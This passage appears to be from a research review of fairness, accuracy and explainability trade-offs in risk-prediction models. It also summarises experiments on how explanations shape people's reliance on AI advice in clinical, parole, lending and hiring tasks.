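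In an invented example, a hospital finds that its disease-prediction model wrongly flags too many older patients, so it raises the threshold for that group until the false positive rate is 10% for both older and younger patients. At a second hospital, older patients without the disease have more heart trouble, which raises their scores, and 25% of them score above the new threshold. The false positive rate for younger patients is still 10%, so the two groups' rates now differ by 15 percentage points.

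In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that are fairer at one hospital are also fairer elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using several methods for improving fairness, and tested them on X-rays from elsewhere in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They compared the results for 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In five combinations, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the correlation was weak. Accuracy in Boston was strongly correlated with accuracy elsewhere in every combination.

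Their explanation is a piece of arithmetic:

new gap = old gap + (change in error for one group − change in error for the other)

Closing the gap in error rates between groups where a model was trained doesn't prevent a gap from opening elsewhere. One model, trained on X-rays from Stanford, wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, that error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

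Yang and colleagues found a way to choose models that are more likely to be fair at other hospitals, using data from the first hospital alone. Models trained to diagnose disease also learn to detect a patient's age, sex and race from the image, and may use them as shortcuts. When the researchers chose the models whose internal features carried the least information about these attributes, the fairness gaps at other hospitals were smaller on average than when they chose the models that had been fairest at the first hospital. This approach is not suitable for every disease, because age and sex sometimes affect the risk. The fairness methods also involved a trade-off that the impossibility theorems predict. For the task of identifying healthy X-rays, models with more equal error rates had less equal calibration.

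A model may become less fair in a new setting, but this is not certain. When Wong and colleagues compared the new sepsis model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity at their four sites, the differences mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no sign that any group was at a separate disadvantage. They had to check each site to learn this, which is difficult when groups are small. In the skin study, the comparison of photographs from older women with one condition used 61 American cases and 18 Colombian ones. A single clinic would have fewer and could easily miss a serious gap.

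## Tests on recorded data of whether accuracy, simplicity and fairness conflict

The impossibility theorems show that some goals for a risk score conflict with each other, but they don't show how much accuracy a county would lose by choosing a simpler or fairer model. Researchers estimate that loss by building many models from the same records and comparing them.

### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

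When data about people fit in a table, the usual black-box model is a set of boosted trees. It adds up the predictions of hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. A newer alternative is the tabular foundation model, a neural network already trained on many other tables. It takes the new table's past cases as input and makes predictions without further training.

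*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds with simpler models on data from 442,067 adults in an American telephone survey. The models had to identify those who said they had ever had a heart attack. With 37 facts about each person, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.8405, an additive model 0.8430, and the best of the ten models, a foundation model called TabICL, 0.8440. The additive model scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

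The choice of facts mattered far more than the choice of model. Earlier studies of this survey had reported AUROCs near 0.89, and every model reached that level once Bin Tareaf and colleagues added two more facts, a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan. Both often come after a heart attack, so including them is leakage. Adding them raised the AUROC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models.

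A single survey might happen to suit simple models. *TabArena* (2025) covers 51 datasets and ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins, and, as *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains, 1000 is the rating of a random forest with default settings. If one model's rating is *d* points above another's, it should win on this share of datasets:

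1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d* ÷ 400))

| Model | Elo | Average error reduction from switching to the best method | AUROC if the best method has 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 8.3% | 0.836 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1489 | 7.6% | 0.838 |
| Additive model | 1292 | 14.4% | 0.825 |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% | 0.784 |

By this formula, LightGBM should beat the additive model on about 80% of datasets. Elo reflects how often a model wins, but not by how much, so the third column is a better guide to the size of the gap. The benchmark measures error on yes-or-no tasks by AUROC, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind benchmark claims. The last column therefore converts the averages into AUROCs for a hypothetical task. The additive model's AUROC is about 0.01 below LightGBM's, and the linear model's is about 0.05 below LightGBM's.

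Foundation models have since overtaken boosted trees. They lead a ranking of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026), and *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by one such model's developers, describes them as the strongest predictors on small and medium-sized benchmarks. An additive model probably trails them by more than it trailed LightGBM. But *TabTune* (2025) puts their lead over boosted trees at only 1.5 to 4 percentage points in accuracy. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 did better than boosted trees on diabetes records (0.842 against 0.828) but worse on a large set of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819).

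The gap grows when the outcome depends on combinations of facts. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by complicated interactions. An additive hotline model, even with curves for pairs of facts, could not represent a danger that arises only when three particular facts occur together.

It is also hard to know in advance which readable model will do best. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no outcomes. They did not test points scores such as CHADS2, so there is less evidence on the simplest models. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug research tasks in which decision trees and lists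 of rules were only slightly less accurate than large ensembles.

### Fairness through separate thresholds

A model can become fairer while losing very little accuracy. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) examines four problems in which an organisation could act on only a fixed number of cases. Johnson County in Kansas, for example, could offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. The other problems concerned housing inspections in San Jose, school dropout in El Salvador and an American crowdfunding site for teachers.

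Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy by positive predictive value among the selected cases, and fairness by recall, the share of people with the outcome whom the model selects. Before correction, recall in the Kansas project was about 50% higher for white people than for others. The correction gave each group its own threshold to equalise recall without changing the total number selected. On later data, it changed positive predictive value by no more than one percentage point in any of the four problems.

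The fixed number of places helps explain this. If the county gave 40 of its 500 places to Black people with a 43% chance of returning to jail instead of to white people with a 48% chance, it would expect to reach only two fewer people who would have returned, which lowers positive predictive value by 0.4 points. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where places are plentiful, because thresholds may then have to move further. They also expect larger losses where the recorded data predict much less accurately for one group.

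Developers can also pursue fairness by altering the training data or adding a fairness rule to the training. Researchers have written hundreds of papers on such methods, but Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found none that beat separate thresholds. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, most of them from American census surveys. In each test they took the most accurate model and adjusted its thresholds. At every level of equality in error rates, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as those produced by any other method, within the margin of error.

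Earlier studies reached a different conclusion partly because they compared methods built on different underlying models. Cruz and Hardt corrected for this by resetting each fair model's thresholds to maximise accuracy, which shows how good its scores were before the fairness rule was applied. Some earlier studies also required exact equality between groups from methods that set a separate threshold for each group, but only approximate equality from other methods.

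More recent work gives little reason to prefer elaborate methods. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) found that, on a standard income dataset, adjusting decisions after training worked better than a method that balanced accuracy and fairness during training. *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (Hinkenhuis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested a model for identifying students at risk of failing. The model had a setting meant to trade accuracy for fairness, but changing it had little systematic effect.

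Equalising error rates can still conflict with accuracy. In the heart-attack survey, Bin Tareaf and colleagues reduced a 24-point gap in recall between racial and ethnic groups to 8 points with hardly any extra false alarms, but closing the gap of about 60 points between age groups produced many more false alarms.

### Levelling down

Average results can hide which group a fairness correction makes worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that developers often reach parity by "levelling down", or making the better-served group worse off to close the gap. Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than white ones. Developers could narrow the gap by flagging more Black patients, which would find more of their cancers, or by flagging fewer white patients, which would help nobody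 and leave some white patients untreated.

This happens because developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness rule. Changing low-confidence predictions reduces accuracy least, and both groups include patients with such predictions. Adding flags in one group and removing them in the other therefore equalises recall with the smallest loss of accuracy. Raising the worse-served group's recall to the other group's original level would mean flagging patients classified as healthy with high confidence, which reduces accuracy more.

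The following figures are invented. Each group contains 100 people who will develop cancer.

| Rule | Cancers found in group A | Cancers found in group B | Healthy people scanned | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 80 | 60 | 400 | 26% |
| Equal recall, same number of scans | 70 | 70 | 400 | 26% |
| Lower threshold for group B only | 80 | 80 | 560 | 22% |

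By Rodolfa and colleagues' measure, the second rule achieves fairness without losing accuracy, but it misses ten cancers in group A that the first rule would have found. The third rule finds the most cancers but appears less accurate because it scans more healthy people.

The limit on scans determines which of these comparisons matters. If the clinic can afford only 540 scans, the third rule is impossible, and any extra scans for group B must come from group A. Mittelstadt and colleagues object specifically to losses for one group that are not needed to help the other. Their criticism therefore applies less strongly to Kansas's 500 places than to a screening programme that could pay for more scans.

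To show that fairness methods commonly make results worse for some groups, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, with small changes to the Fairlearn code. In both, the gap between groups closed partly because results got worse for the better-served group. They also cite research by Zietlow and colleagues on image recognition, in which most fairness methods lowered average recall for every group. Reports of fairness tests often give only the difference between groups, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone's results improved. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for each group instead.

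In the heart-attack survey, the additive model with a single threshold detected about 75% of the women who had had a heart attack and 89% of the men. Separate thresholds for women and men reduced the average gap in recall from 12.8 points to 1.3 but kept overall recall at 85%, so recall for men must have fallen to roughly that level. Lowering only the women's threshold would have avoided that fall but would have caused more false alarms among women. The separate thresholds also widened the gap in positive predictive value from 3.8 points to 7.0, the kind of conflict that the impossibility theorems describe.

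Cruz and Hardt show that a developer who insists on exact equality between groups may have to randomise some decisions in every group except the one that is hardest to predict. In their example, allowing a difference of five percentage points made this unnecessary.

### When explanations of the same prediction disagree

A developer who keeps a black-box model and explains it afterwards has to choose an explanation method, and the choice can change the explanation. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. They were not worried about differences in the exact numbers, which they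 thought were not comparable.

Krishna and colleagues trained models on the COMPAS data to reproduce the tool's label of high or low risk from seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants. They compared six attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP. When applied to a neural network, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for some defendants.

Some measures understate how much explanation methods disagree. One counts how many of their top five features two methods share, but when there are only seven features, any two sets of five must share at least three. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 features. On a model that sorts news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs, where the features were large patches of the image.

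Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Of the six methods, two use the model's slope, or how quickly the prediction changes as a feature changes, and another two combine the slope with the feature's value. Methods within each pair agreed well with each other and poorly with the other pair, which makes sense because the pairs measure different things. A defendant who receives only one list of reasons cannot tell which measure produced it.

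When Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, though two methods can agree and both misdescribe the model.

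Explanations can also be less faithful for some groups than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured how closely post-hoc explanations matched the model's behaviour on four datasets. The match differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% worse than the average. A county could therefore report that its explanations are faithful overall while giving minority families much less reliable ones.

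*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) tested six explanation methods on three datasets and found that complex models make such gaps more likely. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were among the methods more prone to them. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023) examined a system that rates surgeons from videos and highlights the moments behind each rating. The highlights matched experts' choices better for some groups of surgeons than for others, and training the system on human explanations narrowed the difference. However, a match with experts does not show that the highlights describe the model correctly.

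### Equally accurate models that treat people differently

Many models can be about equally accurate overall and still make different predictions about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose two loan models each make 130 mistakes on the same 1,000 applicants, and 80 of those mistakes are the same. Each model then makes 50 mistakes that the other avoids, so one model would approve and the other would refuse 100 of the applicants, or one in ten.

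*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) points out that a developer with many equally accurate models can choose a simpler or fairer one without losing accuracy. Developers had such a choice in the heart-attack survey, because the additive model was practically as accurate as the other models. A developer who tries only one kind of model may never discover such an alternative.

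However, a refused applicant can fairly ask why the bank didn't use an equally accurate model that would have approved the loan. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that Black, Raghavan and Barocas call this a "crisis of justifiability". It also cites research showing that conflicting predictions are most common near the decision threshold and disproportionately affect minority groups. Choosing a model for its fairness between groups therefore still leaves some individual results partly arbitrary.

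*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that even additive models, which are readable, can display quite different patterns when their accuracy is similar. A doctor who approves one model's curves may therefore be approving one of several explanations that fit the data equally well.

In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave different predictions for individual patients. More flexible models conflicted less where they were also more accurate. Combining several models and withholding a prediction when they disagreed also helped. A hotline could use the same method and send cases to a screener without a score when its models disagree, though someone would still have to decide those cases. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* recommends that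 developers tell the organisations using a system when its predictions conflict with those of comparable models.

### Language models as risk predictors

General-purpose language models can also make these predictions from a description of a person in words. Zhang and Coston summarise an early comparison by Mallari and colleagues, in which language models were generally worse than conventional models at predicting reoffending. Instructions intended to reduce bias sometimes had unintended effects.

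High accuracy can also be misleading. In *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic predicted reoffending in 100 cases, with accuracies from 34% to 71%. The models that scored 71% gave every person the same label, which was correct for 71 of the 100. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Sometimes the recorded data limit how accurate predictions can be. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether a language model's general knowledge could improve predictions about defendants. Adding the model's forecasts to the recorded facts did not improve the predictions, and those facts alone predicted reoffending poorly.

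Language models are more useful when there is text that a table leaves out. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) examined predictions of housing placement for 471 clients of a homelessness outreach organisation. The models received each person's recorded facts and, in some versions, a summary of earlier case notes. Zhang and Coston report that training the models further with those summaries could improve both accuracy and measures of fairness between groups. The fairness results for small groups are uncertain because there were so few clients.

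*Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) suggests a similar use in low-security correctional facilities, where a standard risk questionnaire and other recorded facts were only mildly predictive of reoffending. A language model turns text into profiles of residents' behaviour, which a conventional statistical model can use as additional inputs. Researchers can check these profiles against human readings of the same text before anyone relies on the final prediction.

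## Experiments on how people use predictions and explanations

People can ignore a good prediction or do harm by following a bad one. Tests on recorded data detect neither problem, so researchers run experiments in which they control which predictions and explanations people see, then compare the resulting decisions.

### The standard design and how to score reliance

Experiments usually compare the decisions participants make alone, with a model's prediction, and with both the prediction and an explanation of it. Some researchers take each participant through all three conditions in turn on the same case, while others randomly assign each participant to one. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under all three conditions. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with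 the prediction, and 88.5% accurate when they also saw a map of the image areas that influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

Accuracy alone does not show whether people relied on the model appropriately. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) sorts decisions into four kinds.

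| | Person follows the model | Person overrides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental overriding |
| Model is wrong | Detrimental adherence | Corrective overriding |

For yes-or-no decisions, accuracy is the share of correct adherence plus the share of corrective overriding. It can therefore rise even if people get no better at telling good predictions from bad ones. Suppose a model is right in a share *a* of cases, and a person follows it in a share *f* of cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right. Then

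accuracy = *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*).

If the model is right 75% of the time, a person who follows it in 60% of cases will be right 55% of the time. Following it in 80% of cases raises that to 65%. Following the model more often does not affect accuracy if the model is right half the time, and lowers it if the model is right less often than that. To show that an explanation improves judgement, researchers need to find that people follow more of the right predictions without following more of the wrong ones, or reject more of the wrong ones without rejecting more of the right ones.

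An experiment has to include wrong predictions to show whether people become more accurate or only agree with the advice more often. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a pilot that used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made people agree more often would appear to improve their accuracy.

### Whether explanations make people more accurate

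*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) summarises two influential experiments from 2021. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice its large errors, because they concentrated on the model's reasoning rather than the case. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong.

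Mishra and colleagues also cite the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. This comparison is demanding, since an agency may not know in advance whether its staff or its model is better. But the result undermines the common assumption that putting a person in charge of a model combines the strengths of both. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that AI help improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further.

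Most of those explanations were lists of important features, like those that LIME and SHAP produce. Language models can now write explanations in ordinary prose, which people might find easier to use. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people, who predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Three quarters of them also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

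None of the explanations made a detectable difference to accuracy. People followed the model more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. An exploratory analysis suggests this did not help because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. Of the people who saw only the prediction, 30% were more accurate than the model, compared with 23% of those who read one of the two persuasive kinds of explanation, though this difference could be due to chance.

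Explanations can also affect how sure people feel. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 people to find the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. Participants first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation.

| | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
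|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but no more confident. The explanation made them slightly more confident without improving their accuracy. Even a small increase in confidence could matter at a child-welfare hotline, because a screener who feels sure has less reason to ask a colleague or ring the caller back. Most participants would have done better by copying the AI, which they knew had been right about 76% of the time in the past.

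Mishra and colleagues found that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, and gave them advice from GPT-5.1 that was right for 75% of the cars. The odds of a correct decision were 1.16 times as high with an explanation as without one (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.33), and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

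The gain seems to come mostly from people agreeing with the advice more often, which raises accuracy when the advice is usually right, rather than from better judgement. People followed 74.6% of the right advice with explanations and 69.9% without them, but they overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without them. Average accuracy was between 62% and 67% in every condition, whereas accepting every piece of advice would have given 75%.

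Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two extra assessments, one based only on the car's photographs and one only on its specifications. Both came from the same language model, so they could easily share a mistake. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but participants treated it as if it were. Showing the assessments lowered the share of wrong advice that participants overrode from 37.5% to 25.0% when the two agreed, and had no effect when they disagreed.

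An experiment on logic questions had a much better result. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that 60% of the AI's answers were right.

| | AI's answer only | With expert's explanation | With AI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 62.5% | 68.3% | 89.2% |
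| Wrong answers corrected | 27.5% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 55.5% | 72.5% |

Here the AI's explanations improved both halves of appropriate reliance, and participants who read them did better than the AI alone. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference in accuracy is large. One likely reason is that a reader can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself. Mishra and colleagues cite a similar idea from Fok and Weld, who think explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer. Being able to check the argument cannot be the whole reason, because the experts' explanations helped much less. But it suggests caution about applying the result to predictions about people. A screener who reads that a family is high-risk because of three earlier calls can confirm the calls, but cannot check whether the child will come to harm.

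### When the model is biased

People need to override a model most when it makes systematic mistakes about certain kinds of patient or defendant. Regulators have suggested that explanations could protect against such mistakes by exposing them. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, they randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI predictions either with explanations (226 people) or alone (231).

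Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They judged two patients without help, six with AI predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI predictions were systematically biased, according to *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, an American government website about patient safety. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with the predictions.

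| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model, even though they highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the illness. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice these irrelevant highlights and stop relying on the model. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

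Biased predictions lowered accuracy about four times as much as standard predictions raised it (11.3 versus 2.9). On these figures, predictions without explanations would lower a hospital's overall accuracy if more than about one in five were biased, since 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) is 20%.

In the pneumonia project, by contrast, developers and doctors caught the dangerous asthma rule while examining the model before anyone used it. Jabbour's clinicians had to diagnose a patient while also noticing that a highlighted patch of an X-ray was a sign of a faulty model. This suggests that the people who test a model should look for bias, and that an agency shouldn't count on its front-line staff to find it one case at a time.

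### Explanations and fairer decisions

Some researchers hope that explanations will make decisions fairer by alerting people when a model uses race or sex. Schoeffer and colleagues tested this with 600 people, who read short online biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Recruiters use software to make similar guesses when searching for candidates online. The study's AI made stereotyped mistakes, classifying some women professors as teachers and some men teachers as professors.

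One group of participants saw only the AI's recommendations. A second group also saw highlighted words that were relevant to the job, such as "research". A third group also saw highlighted words, but these were associated with gender, such as pronouns or "husband". The highlighted words came from two real models that gave the same recommendation for every biography, so only the explanations differed.

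Participants overrode more recommendations when the explanations showed gendered words than when they showed job-related words. But they overrode right and wrong recommendations alike, and accuracy was between 57% and 60% in all three groups. Without explanations, participants wrongly classed women professors as teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than men professors. Explanations with gendered words narrowed this gap to 9.7 points, while those with job-related words widened it.

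Indiscriminate overriding can narrow such a gap. The biographies included four women professors, three of whom the AI called teachers, and three men professors, whom it classified correctly. If participants overrode a random 30% of recommendations, they would misclassify 60% of the women and 30% of the men, a gap of 30 points. If they overrode 40%, they would misclassify 55% of the women and 40% of the men, a gap of 15 points. The gap would halve even though nobody had become better at recognising professors, and 10 of the 15 points would come from new mistakes about men. As with levelling down, it is debatable whether this is fairer.

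The explanations also affected how fair people thought the AI was. Participants rated its fairness 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5 when they saw job-related words and 2.54 when they saw gendered ones, although the recommendations were identical. Those who rated it least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who rated it most fair overrode 31%. Neither group was better at choosing which ones to override. A company could therefore make a biased system look fairer, and get people to follow it more, by showing explanations that leave out sensitive features.

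Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied a model whose bias was harder to see. They asked 350 people to judge, with a model's help, whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers had deliberately biased the model against women, and it predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model was biased against applicants from women's colleges. The explanation was a chart of how much each fact counted for or against the applicant.

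A chart that included gender helped participants recognise that the model was unfair, but a chart that included the university did not. Few real lenders would put gender into a model, so the less obvious bias, through the university, is probably the more realistic test. In both cases, explanations also made the decisions less equal, because participants approved fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a chart may help people rationalise an unfair prediction instead of challenging it. Explanations did raise measured accuracy, but the researchers had constructed the data so that women repaid late more often, so agreeing with the biased model often counted as correct.

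Participants then learned that the model favoured men and judged ten more applicants. Some of those who saw universities also learned which ones were women's colleges. This information made participants more likely to call the model unfair, but it did not change their decisions without the explanatory charts. When they also had the charts, they approved more women and their decisions became more equal, because they knew what to look for and could see where it had affected a particular applicant.

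The two experiments had different results when an explanation revealed that a model used gender. Schoeffer's participants overrode more of the stereotyped recommendations, while Goyal's approved fewer women. The difference may come from the tasks. A pronoun is plainly no evidence that someone is a professor, but people may assume that a lender has some statistical reason for considering gender. Noticing unfairness did not reliably lead people to make fairer decisions. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which explanations of a biased model made people's decisions less fair even after they stopped seeing the model's predictions.

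### A parole experiment and the effect of chance

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) obtained a more optimistic result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, to grant or deny parole to candidates with profiles adapted from the COMPAS data. Black and white candidates had the same criminal histories and rates of reoffending, as did men and women. Participants decided alone, with an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and a chart of how biased the AI was against an ethnic group. They report that the chart significantly reduced bias by both race and sex compared with deciding alone.

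The study measured bias separately for each participant. For example, it calculated the difference between a participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for white candidates, recorded it as a positive number whichever was higher, and averaged these gaps over all 48 people. But each accuracy figure rested on few decisions. Working alone, each participant made 4 decisions about each group, compared with 8 with recommendations and 16 with the charts.

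With so few decisions, an unbiased person will usually show a gap in accuracy between the groups. Someone with a 60% chance of judging any candidate correctly, whatever the candidate's race, has only a 28% chance of getting the same number right among four Black candidates as among four white candidates. If they get three right in one group and two in the other, the gap is 25 points. Averaging over many participants does not cancel out these chance gaps, because every gap counts as positive.

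Daish and colleagues do not report how large a gap chance alone would produce, but one can calculate it. If a person judges *n* candidates in each group, and P(*i*) is the binomial probability of getting exactly *i* of them right, then

expected gap = Σ P(*i*) × P(*j*) × |*i* − *j*| ÷ *n*,

where the sum runs over every possible pair of scores *i* and *j*. At 60% accuracy this comes to roughly 55 ÷ √*n* percentage points, so four times as many decisions will halve the gap. Participants' accuracy was in fact about 60% in all three conditions. The table compares the reported gaps, in percentage points, with those expected from people who have no bias at all. It assumes a false negative rate of 40%, in line with that accuracy.

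| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per group | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Accuracy gap expected by chance | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Accuracy gap reported, by race | 27 | 17 | 11 |
| Accuracy gap reported, by sex | 24 | 17 | 11 |
| False negative gap expected by chance | 36 | 27 | 19 |
| False negative gap reported, by race | 34 | 26 | 20 |
| False negative gap reported, by sex | 37 | 27 | 18 |

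Chance accounts for nearly all of the reported improvement. It also accounts for the gaps in the first column, so these figures are not evidence that participants were biased when they decided alone. Some accuracy gaps are slightly smaller than expected, possibly because each group contained equal numbers of people who did and did not reoffend, which can reduce random variation a little.

Daish and colleagues write that they considered this problem before the experiment by running a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a design many times with random data. They report that the variability from the unequal numbers of decisions was not significant. They give no figures from the simulation, so it is unclear why its result disagrees with the calculation. They also varied the order of the conditions, but that does not help because each condition kept its own number of decisions.

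Chance would also explain why the gaps between men and women shrank even though the charts dealt only with ethnic bias. It would explain why participants became fairer even though the researchers had generated the recommendations and charts artificially and balanced them so that they didn't help identify who would reoffend. The researchers write that the reason for the improvement remains unclear.

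The study also reports that the positive predictive value of decisions to deny parole rose from 45% to 63%. But half the candidates reoffended, so anyone who judges 60% of them correctly must have a positive predictive value above 50%. The initial 45% may be another effect of the small number of decisions.

Charts of a model's bias may still work, but this experiment cannot show that they do. Researchers could test them by giving every participant the same number of decisions in each condition. They could also subtract one group's average from the other's before taking the absolute value, as Schoeffer and colleagues did, so that random gaps in opposite directions largely cancel out. Daish and colleagues avoided this because real biases in opposite directions would cancel out too. Researchers could instead keep Daish and colleagues' measure, shuffle the candidates' group labels many times,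 and check whether the real gaps are larger than the shuffled ones.

### Designs that helped

Some designs make people think about the case before they accept the model's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which includes asking people to decide for themselves before they see the prediction. Mishra and colleagues report that this reduced overreliance but took more effort. A hotline could adopt the idea by hiding the score until the screener has recorded a first judgement. These records would also help the county find out whether the score improves its staff's decisions.

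The benefit of deciding before seeing the AI's answer depends on how good that first decision is. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who were more confident in their own answer were less likely to switch to a different answer from the AI. Each extra point of confidence on the five-point scale lowered the odds of switching by about 42%. Confidence therefore helps people who are right resist bad advice, but it also makes people who are wrong less likely to use good advice.

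Telling people how uncertain a prediction is can also help. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which information about uncertainty improved decisions more than a prediction alone. They also cite Bo and colleagues (2025), who found that a permanent reminder about the limits of a language model tended to improve appropriate reliance. Other measures in that study reduced overreliance but made people slower.

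An agency could go further and divide the cases between the model and its staff. Cohen and colleagues used existing answers from a second puzzle experiment to calculate the effect of using the AI's answer whenever it was clearly more probable than the alternatives, and the participant's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when participants saw the probabilities and decided everything themselves. This division of cases still needs a proper test, since they calculated its effect only after the experiment. Another objection, for decisions about people's liberty or families, is that nobody would consider the cases left to the model.

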